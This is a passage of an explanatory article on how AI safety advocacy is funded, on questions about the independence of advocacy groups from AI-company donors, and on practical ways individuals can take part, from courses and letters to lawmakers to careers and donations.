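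The Future of Life Institute depends less on yearly grants than most groups do. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it Shiba Inu cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million. On paper, that was more than all the funders in the table combined gave in 2025.

Small donors provide little of the total funding. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000, while Coefficient's averaged about $1.8 million. But small donors can matter a great deal to lobbying groups organised as 501(c)(4)s, because many foundations can't or won't fund them.

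### Wealth from AI companies

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Moskovitz, Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic Ventures also invested. The people or organisations behind four of the funders in the table therefore backed Anthropic in its first year. Coefficient also has AI investments and has promised some of the proceeds to a malaria charity, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

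Much more money may follow from Anthropic's stock-market listing in November. The company has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. Five per cent of that would be almost $90 billion, though much of it may go to causes other than AI safety.

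Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. Coefficient funds Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, with a $36 million grant.

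Donors who fund AI safety campaigns with money from shares in AI companies have a conflict of interest, even if they never tell a group what to do. A campaign that halted the training of frontier models would probably reduce the value of those shares.

A market crash could do the same without any campaign. Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, asked people familiar with AI safety funding how likely frontier developers were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen 2026), one of them cites an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's Claude but would have guessed higher. Another suggests that the lost funding might then matter less, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly.

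### How the money compares with developers' lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip-maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog that investigates the federal government. That was 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in the first nine months of 2026.

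That leaves out the biggest technology companies. Meta alone spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, though on all subjects, not just AI (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Across all industries, Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying*, 2026). Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most.

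AI safety funders gave away about four times as much as that in 2025, but little of it paid for lobbying. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group that closed that year, very roughly estimates spending on direct advocacy at $20 million a year. On that estimate, total spending on AI lobbying, at $130 million, was more than six times as high. The comparison is loose because the total includes spending by clients who favour regulation and lobbying unrelated to safety.

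Public First Action changed the balance of funding in 2026. It had raised more than $80 million by June, according to Axios, and received another $20 million from Anthropic in July. So Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was exaggerating when he told POGO in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic, one of the three companies in POGO's total, wants more regulation, and committees that favour regulation outspent their opponents on the midterms.

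### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress for about two years and closed in 2025 when it ran out of money. It wanted to require frontier developers to get a licence and have independent auditors check their models, and to give the government emergency powers. It also wrote model bills on easier subjects, such as protection for whistleblowers.

The centre's staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff and eight briefings. They say three congressional offices accepted edits that made draft bills noticeably safer, for instance by giving a safety office more power. A former employee who listed these results also admitted that nobody really knows what difference the centre made.

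Donors who had given six-figure sums in 2024 declined to give again in 2025. With about a month's money left, the centre appealed to the public for $1.6 million and did not raise enough. Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, blames the big donors. He says a founder lost interest, mostly for private reasons, and that donors read far too much into this because they have no formal criteria for judging applications.

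*An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of seven posts, argues that the field underfunds advocacy and that good policy ideas need somebody to get them past political opposition and inertia. The series estimates that AI governance groups employ three researchers for every advocate. A former colleague of its author thought the ratio was nearer five to one, and noted that the major funders employ about four times as many academic researchers as people with experience in advocacy.

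Donors have reason to be cautious about advocacy because a clumsy campaign can turn AI into a partisan issue or help pass a poor law that lasts for decades, while a bad research paper usually just wastes money. Green-Lowe's side replies that AI would become a political issue anyway, and the 2026 elections support this view.

The centre also hired too quickly, some employees were badly matched to their jobs, and staff disagreed about its direction. People familiar with the funding decisions said these problems mattered more than any dislike of advocacy. Open Philanthropy's large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also lobbies for regulation, support their account.

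The centre's closure is better evidence that the field has too few donors than that donors with shares in Anthropic abandoned the centre because it wanted to license AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round, yet his fund had supported the centre several times. When a handful of donors lost confidence in the centre, perhaps for good reasons, it had almost no other sources of money, regardless of how many congressional offices would still have met its staff.

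### Do the groups help established companies?

Critics say that safety rules help the leading companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors that a newcomer can't. In *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, Earle (2026) quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, who told the New York Post, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." Earle also says that some members of Congress suspect AI companies of trying to control the market. Carney (2026) goes further in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*. Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control of the agency that regulates it, but Carney thinks the AI industry doesn't need to do this because it is "the father of the regulations".

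OpenAI helped word the July petition on pacing AI, and Anthropic drafted a federal bill. But OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, which they would have had little reason to do if it had been designed to protect the leading companies. SB 53's revenue threshold also exempts start-ups from its main duties.

The charge is more convincing on trade with China. Anthropic wants tighter limits on exports of advanced chips and action against "distillation", in which a company trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Both would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors and do Anthropic little harm. Public First Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund also support chip controls. These measures may still be good for national security, but a company's support for them is no evidence of whether it would accept limits on itself.

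A ban on training stronger models could also protect today's leading companies. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would still let people use existing models, so companies that already sell good ones might keep their customers without facing new competitors. But they would lose the growth that investors have paid for. Gage reports that Leading the Future, the super PAC funded partly by OpenAI's president, argues that regulation entrenches established companies. If its donors believed that rules would mainly hurt OpenAI's competitors, they would have less reason to spend millions opposing those rules.

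### Is this a broad movement or a small network of donors?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Donald Trump's council of science advisers, calls the groups a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to ABC News. The best evidence for this view is how often the same funders support different groups. Coefficient funds both Kairos, which supports student groups, and Redwood Research, where some of those students later work. A student can therefore discover AI safety, train for a job and start work largely on one foundation's money.

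The funders also have personal ties to Anthropic. Curi describes Coefficient as close to many top AI executives, especially at Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and once ran Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, argues that such connections undermine the independence of groups that warn about AI.

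Some journalism about AI has similar backing. Tani (2026) reports in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that a non-profit close to the safety movement plans to spend that amount on coverage of AI. Transformer, whose figures on election spending are widely quoted, belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has received money from Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Readers should know about this funding, though it doesn't make Transformer's figures wrong, and anyone can check them against federal election filings.

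Support for regulation is much broader than this network, as the polls, the September letter to the Senate and the unions behind Guardrails Alliance show. Some AI researchers give their own money, even when their employer's leaders disagree. Curi names an OpenAI researcher, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, among the donors to candidates who favour regulation.

If Coefficient stopped giving, the public would probably still want AI regulated, and the unions would still campaign. But far fewer people would work full-time on catastrophic risk. The donors therefore have a great deal of influence over who argues for regulation in Washington, though they did not create the demand for it.

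### Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) described the second gift as the AI industry's latest attempt to gain more influence over American policy.

Anthropic defends its funding by saying that the money supports rules that would restrict the company. When it announced the first gift, Anthropic (2026) argued that "effective AI governance means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less" and said that opponents of regulation had far more money. By July, Anthropic (2026) was asking for stricter rules that would let governments fine developers and ultimately block the release of dangerous models.

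Anthropic bans spending this money on elections, but a group that uses it for lobbying and public education can then spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. Dario Amodei has separately given $1 million to a super PAC that supports regulation, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on political money, objects to the AI industry's political spending whatever policies it supports. It groups Anthropic with OpenAI and their investors as "Big AI" and argues that a few rich donors drown out everyone else. On this view, Anthropic's support for regulation doesn't justify its spending, because the company still has far more say than an ordinary citizen over the rules it will have to follow.

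Anthropic had provided less than a quarter of Public First Action's money by the end of June, and at most about 40% after its second gift. Even so, a group would find it hard to ignore the wishes of a donor that gives $40 million in six months. Anthropic's influence may appear in what the group doesn't demand. None of the priorities that Anthropic listed for the group in February would stop the company from training a more powerful model.

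### Three tests of independence

A reader can ask three questions about any advocacy group:

- **Does it say who funds it?** Without this information, nobody outside the group can answer the other two questions.
- **Has it opposed its funders' interests?** A group that has criticised a large donor in public has shown that it is willing to risk the money.
- **Would its proposals bind its funders?** A rule that applies only to a donor's competitors deserves more suspicion than one the donor would also have to obey.

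Public First Action is only partly independent of Anthropic, one of its funders. Anthropic announced its own gifts, but the non-profit doesn't have to name its other donors. It has had no well-known public dispute with Anthropic. But it opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes stronger protections, so it could still reject a weak federal bill that Anthropic supported. Its proposals on transparency and on biological and cyber risks would bind Anthropic, while its proposals on chip exports would mainly hurt Chinese companies. Readers can reasonably treat it as an ally of Anthropic that wants real rules, but not as a source of criticism of the company.

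The Future of Life Institute does better. It names its largest donors, and one of them, Buterin, made his fortune in cryptocurrency, so he has no obvious interest in which AI company wins. Elon Musk paid for the institute's first research programme, yet its AI Safety Index gave his company, xAI, a failing grade. Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, invested in Anthropic, which ranks first in the index. That looks awkward, but outside experts set the grades and gave Anthropic only a C+. The institute also supports a ban on superintelligence, which would stop Anthropic from building the technology that much of its value depends on.

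Vitalik Buterin's gift made the Future of Life Institute unusually independent of other donors. It also means the institute could keep campaigning for years even if most of its supporters came to think it was wrong, whereas the Center for AI Policy had to close soon after its donors lost confidence.

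## How can an individual join or help?

People can help AI safety groups with anything from an hour of their time to a whole career. Most ways to help are free, and many suit people who live outside the United States or have no technical training.

### An hour or two

The easiest way to follow the subject is through a newsletter. The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute both publish free ones, and the institute says its newsletter goes to more than 70,000 people. Both groups are campaigners, so it helps to read other coverage too.

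BlueDot Impact's *The Future of AI Course* is also free and takes about two hours, at the student's own pace. It explains how today's AI works, why far more powerful systems might arrive this decade, and how they could affect people's work.

People who prefer to ask questions in person can try a public library. The AI Safety Awareness Project, a 501(c)(3), holds public events in American libraries and trains their staff. It has worked with state libraries from Hawaii to Rhode Island and with city libraries in Chicago, Seattle and Oakland, according to Chi Hack Night's *Online* (2026). Anyone whose library doesn't have an event can suggest one to the staff. *Online* also announces a Zoom talk by the project on 8 December.

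### Does contacting lawmakers work?

Writing to a lawmaker takes less than an hour. Neblo (2025) told Congress in *The Future of Constituent Engagement* that only about one eligible voter in seven had contacted their representative in the past year. Of the survey respondents who hadn't, more than 40% thought members of Congress didn't care about their concerns. Two experiments in state legislatures suggest that this view is too pessimistic.

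Daniel Bergan, who studies political communication at Michigan State University, published the first experiment in 2009. A coalition in New Hampshire was campaigning for smoke-free workplaces and wanted its supporters to email their legislators. According to 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), Bergan randomly divided 120 legislators into two groups, and the coalition's software directed emails to only one of them. Because the groups were random, any large difference in how they later voted was probably due to the emails.

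In an experiment with New Hampshire legislators, emails raised support on the critical votes by about 20 percentage points, according to Bergan (2023), in *Seeking Policy Impact?*. Each legislator had received only about three emails, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a review of the evidence. Such a large effect from so few emails is less surprising in New Hampshire than elsewhere, because each legislator there represents only about 3,000 people. Because the experiment included so few legislators, the true effect could be much smaller or larger than 20 points.

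Bergan and Rick Cole then tested phone calls in Michigan, where a coalition wanted a law against bullying in schools. A consulting firm called constituents, described the bill, and put those who supported it through to their legislator's office. The researchers randomly assigned the state's 148 legislators to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports that legislators assigned any calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Higher targets made no detectable difference, perhaps because state legislators hear from so few constituents that a small number of calls is enough.

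Neither bill was much like a federal law on frontier AI. Bergan expects constituents to have less influence on prominent or polarising issues, and AI became prominent in 2026. Congress also gets far more mail than state legislatures. An average House office received an estimated 65,000 emails in 2020, and staff think at least two-thirds of messages are copies of a template. Junior staff and interns log the messages, and only about half of offices send the member a summary. *Writing Your Representatives* uses a rough model to estimate that 19,000 messages would have a 1% chance of changing the outcome of a vote in Congress. State legislators are therefore a better choice for someone with time to write only one letter, if a relevant bill is before them.

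Professional lobbyists don't necessarily do better. *The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. It found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' positions. But the lobbyists met each legislator only once or twice, and lobbying may depend on longer relationships. A constituent can also offer first-hand evidence of what a voter wants, which a lobbyist can't.

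ControlAI says 30,000 people have sent lawmakers 160,000 messages through its online tools, far more than in either of Bergan's experiments. That is about five messages per person, though an American can write to two senators and a representative at once. If the messages were divided equally among the members of Congress and the House of Commons, each lawmaker would have received about 135 in 14 months, a tiny part of a congressional office's mail.

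The count doesn't show whether lawmakers read the messages or voted differently because of them. ControlAI also briefed many lawmakers in person, so the effect of the messages is hard to separate from that of the meetings. ControlAI could measure the messages' effect by copying Bergan's method and asking supporters to contact a randomly chosen half of lawmakers first.

### How to write a message that counts

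Lawmakers pay most attention to their own constituents. Many state legislative offices throw away messages from anyone else, according to Faunalytics' *Communicating With U.S. Legislators*. By convention, British MPs deal only with their own constituents.

Personal messages to lawmakers work better than template ones. In a survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that studies how Congress works, 92% of congressional staff said individual emails from constituents would influence an undecided lawmaker, and 94% said the same of visits. Staff have an obvious reason to claim that they listen to voters, but they are openly suspicious of template messages. The foundation's *How Capitol Hill Is Coping With the Surge in Citizen Advocacy* reports that half of the staff surveyed believed groups sent such messages without the constituents' knowledge or consent.

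AI may make this suspicion worse. Legislators used to treat a large volume of mail as a sign that voters cared, because it took effort to produce, but *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017) notes that technology had already made it easy. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that some government agencies are considering ways to screen out comments that AI may have written. Someone who supports AI oversight should probably write their own letters.

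*Talking to Congress*, a guide for advocates, recommends combining a specific request, such as support for a named bill, with a personal story. Knowing what the legislator already works on also helps, as does citing a study, especially with a lawmaker who disagrees. Bergan and two colleagues asked local politicians to judge an imaginary email about the minimum wage. The politicians thought less of writers they disagreed with, but were more likely to believe that a writer understood the issue if the email summarised relevant research.

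People who ask friends to join should be careful about frightening them. 50CAN describes an experiment in which Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline emailed 101,451 people about climate change. Adding a paragraph on the threat to readers' health or food made them more sympathetic to the cause, but 13% to 15% fewer signed a petition. Nobody appears to have tested whether warnings about extinction have the same effect.

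All this advice works equally well for someone who thinks AI regulation would do more harm than good.

### A few hours a week

BlueDot Impact runs free online courses in which about eight people meet with a facilitator for two hours a week and spend another two or three hours reading. It recommends starting with AGI Strategy, a 25-hour course on the incentives and risks of AI development, taken over five weeks or in five full days. Its Technical AI Safety course lasts six weeks or six days. Discussion groups meet in many time zones, so the courses suit people outside the United States and those with jobs. BlueDot Impact's *Am I the right fit for BlueDot's courses?* discourages applications from anyone who can't spare five hours a week.

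Another online course, the *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course*, follows the Center for AI Safety's textbook. It is for people of all backgrounds and includes an extra week for those who know nothing about machine learning. Its winter 2025–26 round ran from November to January, so applicants will need to check whether the organisers have announced another.

Students can apply for a reading fellowship if their university has an AI safety group. Groups tend to recruit in the first weeks of term, and joining a mailing list, such as VAISI's at the University of Virginia, is the simplest way to avoid missing the deadline.

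PauseAI's local chapters suit people who want to campaign and who agree that governments should halt the training of more powerful AI. Someone who only wants better audits would probably be happier elsewhere. Volunteers need no technical training, and taking part costs little beyond travel. Much of the work is quieter than marching, such as writing to politicians and meeting them. A newcomer can attend one meeting or lawful protest before taking on a regular role.

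The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI better suits people who would rather join a professional society than a protest movement. The computer scientist Stuart Russell is its president. It publishes policy papers, supports research and holds conferences, the first in Paris in 2025. It has more than 2,000 members worldwide, according to the CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation that recently became an affiliate.

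The association's council includes researchers on AI ethics and the head of a child-safety group, so members don't have to choose between present harms and catastrophic risk. But one of its funders, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) records a grant of $1.95 million to the association.

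### Starting a student group

A student at a university without a group can start one for very little money, but should expect it to take a lot of time. The experience of existing groups suggests this order:

1. Check a directory of AI safety groups, and ask other student societies whether anyone has already tried.
2. Find at least one other organiser, preferably someone who will graduate later.
3. Apply to Kairos's Pathfinder programme for a mentor and money, or, at an American university, contact the AI Safety Seeding Initiative.
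4. Register the club with the university so that it can book rooms.
5. Hold an introductory meeting with food at the start of term, and close applications for the reading group within about two weeks.
6. Run one group of six to eight students with a syllabus borrowed from another university.
7. Train a successor well before the founders leave.

For a group of eight that meets eight times, Pathfinder's first $500 allows just under $8 per person for each meal. The programme also supports groups outside the United States.

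Common mistakes include setting homework and promising research projects that nobody on campus is qualified to supervise.

If fellows stay on at the same rate as Georgia Tech's, a founder's first group of eight would produce only one or two regulars. If one of them is willing to lead the next group, the club has a good chance of surviving.

### Working on AI safety full time

A career in AI safety is a much bigger commitment, so it makes sense to try the work before giving up a job or a degree. Beginners can start with SPAR's part-time online projects. ARENA teaches engineering skills in London for about five weeks and expects some coding experience. MATS lasts at least ten weeks, in Berkeley or London, and suits people with some experience. These details come from the *Programs Directory* (2026), a personal list from June, which warns that dates and pay change with every round, so applicants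 should check each programme's own website.

People without technical training can work in policy, communications, operations or recruitment. Advocacy groups advertise these jobs, and 80,000 Hours lists openings across the field. Someone who already knows how a legislature, a newsroom or a trade union works may be more useful to a campaign than another new computer science graduate.

Government jobs offer more direct influence over oversight but often require citizenship. Most US federal civil service jobs are open only to Americans. People elsewhere can look at the UK AI Security Institute or regulators in their own country.

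### Choosing a group

People who agree that AI needs more oversight may still want very different things, and the groups also differ in what they want. The table lists only groups mentioned earlier.

| Main concern | Groups | Usual methods |
|---|---|---|
| Safety laws for frontier developers | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode | Lobbying and drafting bills |
| Developers that break their promises | The Midas Project | Investigation and publicity |
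| A halt to more powerful AI | PauseAI | Lawful protest and lobbying |
| A ban on superintelligence | ControlAI | Briefing lawmakers |
| A permanent ban on superintelligence | Stop AI | Civil disobedience |
| Privacy and surveillance | Electronic Privacy Information Center, Fight for the Future | Lawsuits and campaigns |
| The power of AI companies over workers and the public | AI Now Institute | Research and policy advice |
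| Misinformation, copyright and the environment | Pull the Plug | Marches |

There are plenty of groups for people who worry about surveillance or jobs but think extinction is unlikely, and for people who think present harms are serious but losing control of AI would be worse. A person can also support one group of each kind, since the two kinds can work together, as they did when they signed September's letter to the Senate.

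Before joining a group, it is worth reading its most ambitious demand as well as its latest petition, since a group that wants a worldwide halt may also support letters that ask for much less. A prospective member should also look for a code of conduct and ask how organisers deal with people who talk about violence. Recent news reports often reveal disputes that a group's website leaves out. A group should also be willing to say who funds it.

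Pressure to make a quick sacrifice is a bad sign. Nobody needs to leave university or spend their savings to find out whether they like the work.

### Gifts, elections and arrests

American donors can generally deduct gifts to an organisation's 501(c)(3) arm but not to its 501(c)(4). The two can have very similar names, and donors can use the Internal Revenue Service's online search tool to check which one they are giving to. From the 2026 tax year, people who take the standard deduction can also deduct up to $1,000 in cash gifts to most charities, or $2,000 for a married couple filing jointly. Donors in other countries usually get tax relief only on gifts to charities that their own government recognises.

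Federal law bars foreign nationals from giving money to candidates, parties or super PACs in American federal, state and local elections. The ban doesn't apply to permanent residents (green card holders). Giving through an American friend is also illegal. Foreign nationals may give to charities and volunteer for campaigns, but they can't help decide how a campaign spends its money.

Lawful protest carries little legal risk in most democracies, but civil disobedience means deliberately breaking the law. Wynd Kaufmyn of Stop AI was sentenced to jail for it. A conviction can also make it harder to get a job or a visa, and a non-citizen may lose the right to stay in the country. Laws vary by place. In England and Wales, protesters who chain themselves to a building can now go to prison for that alone if it causes serious disruption. Anyone considering civil disobedience would do well to talk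 to a lawyer first and ask whether the group will pay for their defence.
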